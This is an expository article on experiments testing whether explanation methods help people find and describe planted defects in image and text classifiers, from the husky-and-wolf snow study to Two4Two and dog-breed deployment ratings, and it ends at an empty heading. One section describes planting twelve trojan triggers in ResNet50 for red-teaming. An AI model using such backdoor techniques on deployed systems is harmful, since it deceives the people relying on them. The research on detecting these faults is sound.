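# Finding and describing the defects of classifiers with the help of explanations, as a test of human understanding

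## What the test asks of people, shown by the husky and wolf experiment

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "wolf" or "husky" for a photograph. Developers usually build one by collecting examples with known labels, using a learning algorithm to fit a model to most of them (the training data), and measuring the model's accuracy on the rest. The model may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so researchers have built explanation methods to help people understand why a model gives its outputs. One way to test whether a method does this is to give people a faulty classifier, show them explanations of its predictions, and see whether they can find and describe the fault.

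### Accurate for a bad reason

A model can score well on held-out examples and still decide badly, because those examples come from the same collection as the training data and share its quirks. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of the held-out posts right, but its predictions relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance. A second version, trained on a copy of the posts with many of these words removed, did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out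 accuracy would have favored the version that did worse on new data.

A word like "Posting" is an irrelevant cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Papers also call it a spurious signal or a shortcut. A defect is a regular fault in how a classifier decides, such as relying on an irrelevant cue or repeatedly failing on one kind of input. Irrelevant cues also occur outside text. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome to be predicted. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes an audio classifier that used laughter to predict applause.

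### What an explanation consists of

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that give people a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation is a short list of the patient's symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu.

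Their own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), produces such lists for any classifier by trial and error. For a photograph it works like this. LIME cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes thousands of copies in which random patches are grey, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model that estimates the classifier's output from a record of which patches each copy kept, choosing the patch weights so as to minimise

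$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros recording which patches the copy keeps. $f(z)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the class in question, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ is the simple model's estimate of that probability, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a factor that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. A cap on the number of patches with non-zero weight in $w$ keeps the explanation short enough to read. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights.

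A LIME explanation holds only near one input. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, call this a local explanation and distinguish it from a global one, which covers the whole model. A defect is a fact about the whole model, so people who see local explanations have to look at several and generalise from them. An explanation can also express only what its building blocks allow. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". No selection of patches can show that the model relies on the tone, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

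An explanation that marks the parts of an input that counted most for a prediction is an attribution map, or saliency map, and LIME's output on a photograph is one of these. There are several other families:

- A concept-based explanation gives the degree to which a prediction depends on a feature people can name, such as stripes.
- A counterfactual image is a version of an input altered so that the model's output changes, say from "not smiling" to "smiling". If the alteration touches the mouth, the model is probably looking at the right thing. If it touches something with no causal link to smiling, that points to a shortcut, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains.
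- A training-example ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.
- Feature synthesis makes new images that strongly produce a chosen output, to show what the model responds to. *DEXTER* (2025) presents a method of this kind and reports that, for one classifier's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled.

These families can differ in which defects they reveal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a red patch as an artificial shortcut in the training images, and the model then classified a sheep as a cow. The test photograph contained no patch, so an attribution map of it could not show one. But the training images that most influenced the mistake showed sheep together with the patch.

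### The experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether LIME would help people notice a fault that is hard to see from the data and predictions alone, so they made a classifier with such a fault. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression classifier (a simple model that adds up weighted features) on these photographs, using features from an early layer of Inception, an image network Google had already trained. They ran the classifier on 60 further photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

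The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The experimenters wanted people who already knew that a model can pick up an accidental correlation. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky on snow, which it called a wolf. The students then answered whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the wolves from the huskies. After that they saw the same photographs again with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

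Three independent evaluators read each student's written reasons and decided by majority whether the student had mentioned snow, background or something equivalent as a feature the model might be using.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Later accounts tell the story differently. UCI Applied Innovation, reporting a talk by Singh, describes a student's seemingly accurate classifier that turned out to recognise snow. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) told its own participants that most wolf pictures "happened to include snowy scenes". In the 2016 paper, the experimenters planted the defect deliberately rather than discovering an accidental one. This made the experiment possible, because they knew what was wrong with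 the classifier and could therefore mark the students' answers.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Twenty-seven people is a small sample, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, but chance isn't the main worry for the snow count. Only two students left snow out at the end, so at most two dropped it and between 13 and 15 added it. If each change of answer were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 2 would come up about twice in a thousand tries. The evidence for a fall in trust is weaker. Seven more students lost trust than gained it, but the published totals don't show how many moved in each direction, so the same calculation gives a probability somewhere between about 2% and about 9%.

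It is harder to tell what caused the change, because the same students answered twice, always in the same order. By the second round they had spent longer with the ten photographs, and being asked the same question again is a hint that the first answer missed something. The experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this. It also had no group that saw an uninformative explanation, which would have shown whether people simply try harder when a picture comes with something extra to study.

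Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, pointed out that the last control was missing and reran the husky and wolf task with 242 people, each in one condition only. One group saw no explanations, one saw maps computed without any reference to the model, and the others saw maps from one of six attribution methods, which did not include LIME. After three rounds of training, the group without explanations correctly predicted the model's output on 62.9% of new photographs, and the group with uninformative maps on 61.4%. The group with Grad-CAM, a common attribution method for image networks, reached 84.1%. So attribution maps can help people predict a model that relies on this cue, and not only by keeping them engaged. Nobody in the rerun had to put the cue into words, so it doesn't show how much of the jump from 12 to 25 was due to LIME.

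The 2016 experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison. Every student judged the same bad model, so a student who distrusts all classifiers would have answered the trust question correctly. Similarly, a student who suspects every image classifier of relying on the background would have given a correct written answer here, but would have raised a false alarm (a report that the model relies on a feature when it does not) on a classifier that relied on the animals. Without such a classifier, nobody could count false alarms.

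The cue was also easy to guess. Snow alone accounts for all ten predictions, including the two mistakes, and almost half of the students named it before they saw any explanation. That left only 15 students whom LIME could help, and it makes the result a poor guide to whether explanations help people find defects they would not think of unaided. The marking was generous, because an answer that listed snow among several guesses counted as much as one that singled it out. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the students who named snow in the first round all speculated about other patterns as well. They add that students were much more certain in the second round, but the table records only whether an answer mentioned snow.

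The explanations might also have come out differently. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt a snow-biased classifier and its LIME maps without participants. The maps marked snowy areas, but they depended heavily on the settings for sampling the altered copies. One small rebuild with ten training photographs per class is weak evidence, but it does mean that a failure in such a test need not be the fault of the people taking it.

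### The parts of such a test

Despite its limits, the experiment has all the parts that later experiments have varied. The first is a defect, here the reliance on snow, which the experimenters planted so that they would have an answer key (a record of what the defect is). *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a collection of deliberately faulty models for this purpose. The second is a display, which is whatever people get to look at. Here it was ten photographs with predictions, shown first without attribution maps and then with them. The remaining parts are a question, a format for the answer, and a rule for scoring answers.

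A result depends on the whole combination of defect, explanation method, people and procedure. If the planted defect had been a sepia tone, LIME's patches could not have expressed it, and the students would presumably have done badly, even with the same ability and an otherwise identical procedure. The photographs shown without explanations matter just as much. Later work treats them as a separate condition, the plain-examples baseline, in which people see only inputs and the model's outputs. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) designed a study to test whether explanation methods give people anything beyond this baseline.

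### Four formats for the answer

Answer formats differ in how much people have to supply themselves. The least demanding format asks only for a verdict, such as whether they would trust the model, whether they would use it, or whether it is defective. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of task with 54 people, who had attribution maps to help them identify defective models. Verdicts are quick to collect and mark, but someone guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and a correct verdict can rest on a wrong reason. In the husky and wolf experiment, 17 students distrusted the classifier before seeing the explanations but only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it without naming the actual fault. Afterwards, three still trusted it but only two had failed to mention snow, so at least one student named the cue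 and trusted the model anyway.

Picking out the features that the model relies on, from a list the experimenters supply, requires more of people. Sixt and colleagues gave 240 people this task, using synthetic images in which the experimenters controlled how much each attribute mattered to the model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* uses a similar task, but the display already lists the concepts that the model uses, and people mark the ones that seem irrelevant. This is useful for repairing a model, but much of it needs only common sense about the subject. For example, someone who has never seen the classifier can say that snow should not decide whether an animal is a wolf.

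Trigger recognition uses models that contain a trojan, a planted wrong response that one particular feature, the trigger, sets off. People look at the output of an explanation method, often synthesised images, and have to pick the trigger from a list of candidates. Synthesised images can be distorted or fragmentary, so people must work out what the images show before they can match them to a candidate.

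In free description, people write in their own words what the model is doing, as the students did when they explained how the classifier told wolves from huskies. Because they have no options to choose from, guessing helps them much less, and they may report a fault that the experimenters never thought of listing. However, somebody has to decide which wordings count as correct.

Asking people to repair the model differs from all of these formats, because people can sometimes fix a model without understanding what is wrong with it. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants corrected a model's predictions by adjusting its internal components. On the fourth attempt, one participant fixed an error caused by misleading text in a picture without having identified the problem or the component responsible. Every participant succeeded in both repair tasks, so the repair score could not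 distinguish those who had recognised the failure from those who had not.

### Why researchers wanted a right answer

It would be much easier to show people explanations and ask whether they find them helpful. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that most evaluation at the time came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They accepted that explanations that strike people as reasonable pass at least a first test, but argued that this can't settle comparisons, for example between a model that uses few features and one that reasons from typical examples. They proposed experiments in which people do a simplified version of a real task, such as forward simulation (predicting the model's output on a given input), and said that in practice an explanation should, among other things, help people identify errors.

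Later evidence supports the suspicion about ratings, though some of it comes from tasks without a classifier. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people learn to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. A third of them got explanations with real information, a third got empty ones that added nothing new, and a third got none. Those with real explanations made significantly smaller errors in a later test than those with empty ones, yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. (On the same error measure, the advantage of real explanations over none at all fell short of significance, so this is better evidence against the ratings than for the explanations.)

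A task with a right answer can also mislead. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) raises the possibility that people who do well when told to study an explanation will do no better when they are focused on a decision of their own. This concern applies to defect-finding, where people can more or less tell from the experimenter's questions that there is something to find. Most explanation research, however, doesn't test people at all. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on the subject and found 128 that included a human study of any kind.

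## How a classifier with a known defect is made and checked

To mark the answer "it goes by the snow" as correct, an experimenter has to know that the classifier relies on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues checked this on further photographs. The check matters as much as the choice of training photographs, because a classifier trained on data with an irrelevant cue doesn't necessarily rely on that cue.

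### Why biased training data are not enough

Sixt and colleagues point out that a model's reliance on a cue also depends on the network's architecture, the training procedure and the random numbers from which training starts. If the model ignored the cue but the experimenters scored answers by the bias in the data, they would mark a participant who correctly reported this as wrong and give the point to one who merely guessed that the model uses the cue.

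Equally biased data can produce very different models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* trained the same type of network on several collections of 1,000 images. In one version of each collection, 98% of one class had a particular cue and 98% of the other class lacked it. One task was to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright, and the cue was the background's brightness. Another was to tell blond from non-blond celebrities in portraits, and the cue was their gender.

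To measure how much each model relied on the cue, the researchers sorted unseen test images into four groups by class and cue, and looked at the accuracy in the worst group. A model that ignored the cue should do about equally well in all four, while one that used only the cue would get almost everything right where class and cue are paired as in training, and almost everything wrong where they aren't. The worst-group accuracy was 1.8% for the squares and 38.2% for hair colour, so the first model relied almost entirely on the background, while the second can't have relied on gender alone.

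The researchers had expected this, because networks tend to learn simple cues over complicated ones. Brightness is a simple feature, while gender shows only in a combination of features such as beard, chin and makeup. The true tasks also differ, so the cue's complexity may not fully explain the result. As with the newsgroup posts, held-out accuracy was higher for the worse model. On validation images with the same bias, the squares model scored 97.5% and the hair-colour model 92.0%.

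### A tag, a stripe or a blur on one class

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained defective models mainly on medical images. In one task, a model sorts X-rays of hands into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. Before training, they altered the pre-puberty images by pasting in a hospital's tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. They left the labels unchanged, so a network could learn to recognise pre-puberty from the bones, from the alteration, or from both. They did the same with X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and trained five models per condition from different random starts.

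To find out what a given network had learned, they defined a spurious score. It starts from images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class in question. The experimenters add the cue to each of these images, and the score is the share that the model now assigns to the class. As a formula:

$$SC_{c,j}(f)=P\bigl(f(x^{+c})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for image $x$, $j$ is the class that had the cue in training, and $x^{+c}$ is the same image with the cue $c$ added. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand images to classes other than pre-puberty. If the experimenters paste the tag into all 200 and the model then assigns 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 180/200 = 0.90.

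The condition $f(x)\neq j$ excludes predictions that the tag did not cause. If a model that ignored the tag completely had already assigned 50 other untagged images to pre-puberty, counting those images would give it a score of 50/250 = 0.20 instead of 0.

Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as defective if it scores above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A model in which 100 of the 200 images switched would count as neither. The normal models serve as the sound classifier that the husky and wolf experiment lacked.

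A high score shows that adding the cue is usually enough to produce the prediction, but not how the model decides when the cue is absent. A network that scores 0.90 may still predict accurately from the bones in untagged images, so a participant who sees only those images may have no visible fault to find. The paper gives the cut-offs but not the scores of its own models, so readers can't tell whether the blur changes predictions as reliably as the tag does. This would be useful to know when people miss the blur.

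### Animals with adjustable parts

With real X-rays, experimenters can test the cues they have thought of, but they can't vary everything else in the picture. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) therefore presents a program that draws every image from scratch and lets experimenters set each attribute.

Their second reason for avoiding photographs was that people bring their own knowledge to them. In an earlier study, some participants reasoned about horse-riding equipment, so their answers depended partly on what they knew about horses. Medical images are meaningful only to experts, and researchers can seldom recruit many of them. Pasting photographed objects onto new backgrounds gives more control, but the result can look odd, for example when a dog appears in a bamboo forest. Sixt and colleagues add that such pictures make people suspect the background immediately.

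Participants have no prior opinions about the program's two abstract animals, Peekies and Stretchies. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and a pair of legs at either end. One pair of legs always points outwards. The other pair points outwards in a Stretchy and inwards, towards the middle of the body, in a Peeky. The experimenters can also set the colour of the animal and of the background (each from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's posture and position.

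Sixt and colleagues put two biases into the data for their 2022 experiment, one in colour and one in the shape of the blocks. The legs' position runs from 0 to 1, with low values for Peekies and high values for Stretchies. Between 0.48 and 0.52 both animals are equally likely, so the legs' position doesn't distinguish them. In this band, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, while further out the colour gradually became random. A network that learns the colour therefore gains accuracy on the ambiguous animals. Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but in the ambiguous band the shape was random. Shape was therefore correlated with the class but added no information beyond the legs' position. Background and posture were random throughout.

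Whether the finished network would use the shape was impossible to tell from the data, but the generator made it possible to measure. It can draw the same image twice with only one attribute changed. The network's output for each image is a single number, the logit, whose sign decides between the two animals and whose size reflects how certain the prediction is. From many such pairs, the researchers calculated three figures for each attribute:

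- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted animal changes.
- The logit change is the median size of the change in the logit, ignoring its direction.
- $R^2$ measures how well a straight line predicts the change in the logit from the change in the attribute.

If $\Delta y_i$ is the change in the logit for pair $i$, $\widehat{\Delta y}_i$ the line's estimate of it, and $\overline{\Delta y}$ the average change, then

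$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\Delta y_i-\widehat{\Delta y}_i)^2}{\sum_i(\Delta y_i-\overline{\Delta y})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means that the line predicts every change exactly, and 0 means that it predicts no better than the average does.

| Attribute | Flip rate | Median logit change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
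| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The flip rate is nearly the same for shape and background, and bending the animal moves the logit slightly more than changing its shape does. However, a given change of shape tends to push the output in the same direction, while a new background pushes it in either direction with no pattern. The researchers' answer key therefore counts legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

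$R^2$ does not measure the size of an effect, so an attribute that moved the logit by a tiny amount, but always in proportion, would score close to 1. It can also miss a cue whose effect depends on another attribute. Schuessler and colleagues mention that their program can make colour predictive only when the animal is rotated beyond a certain amount. If blue counted towards Peeky at some angles and towards Stretchy at others, the effects could cancel out and leave an $R^2$ near 0 for a cue that the network used heavily. The 2022 data contained no such combination, so this problem probably does not affect the low figures for background and posture.

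I would be more careful about the shape answer.

A participant who looks at images sorted by the network's output will notice that those it confidently classifies as Stretchies mostly have round blocks. They would notice this even if the network ignored shape, because round blocks go with outward legs in the data. A participant can therefore answer correctly about shape from the data alone.

### Twelve triggers in one network

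Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted defects in ResNet50, a widely used image network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. They trained it further on altered data so that each of 12 triggers causes a particular wrong answer, chosen at random. For example, a fork in the picture makes the network more likely to answer "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers work on any picture, and the others each work on only one class. One of these is a strawberry patch that makes the network mistake a red wolf for a goose.

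| Type of trigger | What appears in the picture | Triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small inserted image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture over the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object | An object that was there when someone took the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

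The success rate is the share of validation images with the trigger for which the network gives the planted answer. It is roughly comparable to the spurious score. With the cut-off of 0.85, seven of the eight patches and styles would count as defects, wood grain (82%) would fall just short, and all four natural objects would count as neither defective nor normal. But a network would give the planted answer by chance for only about one picture in a thousand, so even the fork's 31% is a large effect. Casper and colleagues don't explain why the natural objects worked less well as triggers. Forks vary in size, angle and setting, while a patch looks much the same every time, which probably makes the link harder to learn for natural objects.

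The further training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.9 percentage points, so its overall score would hardly reveal the triggers. Looking through ordinary test photographs wouldn't reveal them either, because none contains a clownfish patch. The researchers use triggers to test whether a method can reveal faults that the available data don't show.

The triggers also differ from the hospital tag in that nothing else in the picture supports the planted label. A tagged X-ray really does show a hand before puberty, so the bones support the same answer as the tag, whereas a picture with a fork in it doesn't show a cicada. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, similarly distinguish deliberately planted triggers from cues that occur naturally in training data. (Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was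 reading its examiner's body language.) They argue that natural cues influence the model less and are harder to detect, because they almost always appear next to genuine features of the class. Casper and colleagues concede that finding their triggers may be much easier than debugging a real model, because planted links tend to be strong.

### Defects that nobody planted

Researchers have found many defects in ordinary models. The reproducibility study cites a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, which Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019, and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital. These defects are realistic by definition, but they come without a complete answer key. Finding the tag identifies one thing the model relies on, but doesn't rule out other irrelevant cues or explain how the model recognises horses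 in pictures without a tag. An experimenter could therefore mark "it uses the tag" as correct, but couldn't safely mark a different answer as wrong.

Recognizing a defect can also take an expert. The same study includes 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network has to classify as "primordial" or "growing". The valid criterion is the number of cell layers around the follicle, but a layperson might think size a sensible one, because about 83% of the primordial follicles are small and about 80% of the growing ones are large. The uncorrected network classified 84.5% of the test images correctly overall, but only 48.1% in the worst group.

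The researchers used Spectral Relevance Analysis, a method introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues, to search for such cues without knowing them in advance. The computer makes an attribution map for every image, compares the maps and groups similar ones into clusters. A person then inspects the clusters and judges whether each reflects a sound way of deciding. A cluster of horse pictures whose maps all mark the same corner would suggest that the classifier relies on a tag there. This saves looking through thousands of maps one by one, but for four of the nine versions of the datasets, the researchers couldn't get clusters good enough to separate images with the cue from images without it. Some of the others needed extensive tuning, and the researchers doubt that somebody who didn't already know the cue would have got the same result.

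The most consistent method of correction in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, doesn't need those clusters. It works as follows:

1. A generator alters each training image until the defective model changes its prediction.
2. An expert judges whether the altered image really shows the other class now. (In the study, a second network trained on balanced data stood in for the expert.)
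3. If the true class hasn't changed, the model must have responded to something irrelevant, and the image goes into the training data with its original label.
4. The model then trains further on the enlarged data.

This gave the best average accuracy across the four groups on six of the nine versions. The average rose from 51.1% to 94.5% for the squares and from 72.5% to 83.9% for the follicles, but it didn't change on one collection of tissue images. A successful correction is some evidence that the suspected cue was part of the fault, but it can't show that the cue was the whole fault. The expert only judges classes, so nobody has to describe the cue in words.

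### Control against realism

The choice of cue can determine which explanation methods are able to reveal it. For example, LIME's patches can't represent a sepia tone. In Two4Two, the colour and the shape belong to the same pixels, so an attribution map that marks the animal doesn't show which of the two the classifier uses. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps of their defective hand models with an ideal map that marks only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag and between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. An appendix table gives much higher figures for what appears to be the same comparison with the blur, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An experiment that used only tags would overstate how well attribution maps work.

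Models also differ in how many faults they contain. Adebayo and colleagues tied each cue to a single class, which keeps the correct answers simple, but real models are probably less tidy. Casper and colleagues put all 12 triggers into one network, but their participants considered one trigger at a time and never had to work out how many there were. In the Two4Two experiment, people had to judge five attributes of the same network, which is closer to inspecting an unfamiliar model.

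When the images are more realistic, the experimenters' list of correct answers is less complete. Any network trained on real photographs will have learned associations that the experimenters neither planted nor measured. For example, Casper and colleagues mention that an ordinary ImageNet network will associate forks with classes related to food. A participant who reported such an association could be right and still get no credit. With Two4Two, the experimenters can test nearly everything that varies in the pictures, but the pictures look nothing like those a classifier would be used on in practice.

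Answers are easy to grade when the classifier relies strongly on a cue, and a cut-off of 0.85 ensures that it does. If Anders and colleagues are right that natural cues have a weaker influence, experiments should include weaker defects too, but then the right answer is debatable. Block shape in Two4Two has an $R^2$ of 0.307, and the researchers counted it as relevant. If they had required at least 0.5, every participant who called shape relevant would have been wrong.

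## Asking people whether a defective model should be used

The simplest question to ask people about a classifier is whether it should be used. A hospital or company has to answer this before adopting a model, and participants can answer it without special vocabulary. In two experiments by overlapping teams, from 2020 and 2022, participants looked at the output of classifiers that sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds, and rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

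### When the predictions give the bug away

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 people acted as quality testers at an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dogs of four breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and an attribution map. After rating the model, they chose a reason for their rating from four options or wrote their own.

The maps came from three methods. Gradient marks the pixels where a small change would affect the model's output most. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

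Participants rated a sound model and four kinds of bug, which the researchers grouped by where the fault enters:

- **Training data.** One model learned from wrong labels. Another learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.
- **Parameters.** The experimenters reset the top layer of a trained model to random numbers.
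- **Inputs.** A sound model received breeds it had never learned.

People firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the method. They also rejected the reset model and the one facing unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases they mostly gave the predicted labels as their reason, and the paper concludes that people rely on predictions rather than attribution maps to identify defective models.

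That conclusion is accurate for these three bugs, but we learn little from it about the maps, because nobody needed them. A tester who reads "pug" under a picture of a beagle already knows that something is wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps. Participants saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so its predictions were probably mostly right.

| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
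|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating fell by two points. For every method, most participants said that the defective model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Participants seem to have used the maps, at least with two of the three methods. The researchers were less convinced because the ratings varied widely and some participants still recommended the model.

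The experiment can't show how much the maps contributed, because it had no baseline in which people saw the examples without maps. The backgrounds alone may have made people suspicious, a risk that Sixt and colleagues warned about for pasted pictures in general. The researchers also caution that people may have relied on the labels because they know dogs. Someone who can't tell whether an X-ray prediction is right might pay more attention to the map.

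The study also shows that a good map doesn't guarantee a good decision. In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. It got 97% right on pictures of the backgrounds alone. They compared the maps of 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. Integrated Gradients came closest, with a similarity of 0.70, against 0.62 for Gradient and 0.63 for SmoothGrad. But people shown Integrated Gradients maps gave the sound and the defective dog classifier the same median rating. The ranking of the methods by their maps therefore didn't predict which ones would help people, though the comparison is loose because the two tests used different networks.

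### Warning half of the participants

Many published successes of explanation methods concern cues that the researchers already suspected. An engineer who receives a finished model doesn't know to look for a hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 200 participants to two groups and told only one of them about possible irrelevant cues. All participants rated how suitable dog classifiers were for deployment and gave a reason.

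The paper calls the participants practitioners, though only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners. About half had trained a model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The paper summarises the result as one about visible cues, but it doesn't specify whether the defective dog model relied on the tag, the stripes or the blur.

Some participants saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw the output of SmoothGrad, TCAV (a concept-based method), or a ranking of training examples.

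TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts with a collection of images that share a feature, such as a tag. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers, its activations. A simple linear classifier learns to separate images with the tag from other images on the basis of these numbers, and its weights give a direction $v_C$ that stands for "more tag". The method then calculates

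$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ is the score of class $k$ as a function of those activations. A positive value means that a small step towards "more tag" raises the score. For the dogs, the researchers used concepts such as floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour.

The training-example ranking estimates how the error on a test image would change if one training example counted for slightly more. It uses influence functions:

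$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

In this formula, $\ell$ is the loss (how wrong the model is on an image), $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the direction in the model's parameters that increases the loss fastest, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. If this direction is the same for the test image $x_t$ and the training image $x_i$, the training image will usually have a large influence. The explanation for a tagged test image might therefore show a row of tagged training images. Exact influences are hard to compute for a large network, so the researchers calculated them for a simpler linear model trained to imitate it.

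The median ratings were as follows. The asterisks are the paper's marks for statistical significance, and its tests included comparing each method's mean rating with the control group's.

| | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
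| Control | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

### What the ratings support

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only with a warning. This is right if "effective" means that the typical participant rejects the defective model, because the only median below the midpoint of the scale was 2, for TCAV with a warning.

But people without a warning did respond to the explanations. The control group gave the defective model a 4, and all three explanation groups gave it a 3, a difference the paper marks as significant. An undecided tester may still ask for more checks before anybody deploys the model. It would be more accurate to say that the explanations made people less willing to recommend the model, without leading them to reject it, than to call the explanations "ineffective".

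A low rating for a defective model is useful only if the sound model is rated higher. With influence functions, the median rating was 3 in all four conditions, so the method seems to have made people hesitant about every model. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the defective model scored one point below the sound one. The control group without a warning rated the two models the same.

With TCAV, the warning lowered the median for the defective model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the median for the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. The warning may simply have made people stricter, which pushed the defective model's median below the midpoint without making anyone better at telling the two models apart. With SmoothGrad, the medians didn't change.

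These results are medians on a five-point scale, which can hide changes in the underlying ratings, and if each person worked with only one method, each median comes from about 25 people. The control group with a warning saw only the predictions, yet its median rating was higher for the defective model than for the sound one. The cue may have made the defective model's predictions look better, or one-point differences may arise easily by chance. Either way, the one-point gaps for SmoothGrad and TCAV are weak evidence that these methods help.

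The difference between known and unknown cues matters especially for TCAV, because somebody has to supply the concepts it tests. If the chart included a bar for the cue, even participants who weren't warned had a hint that a real user wouldn't have. Without that bar, TCAV could reveal the cue only through its effects on other concepts, such as ears and colour.

### Measuring explanations without people

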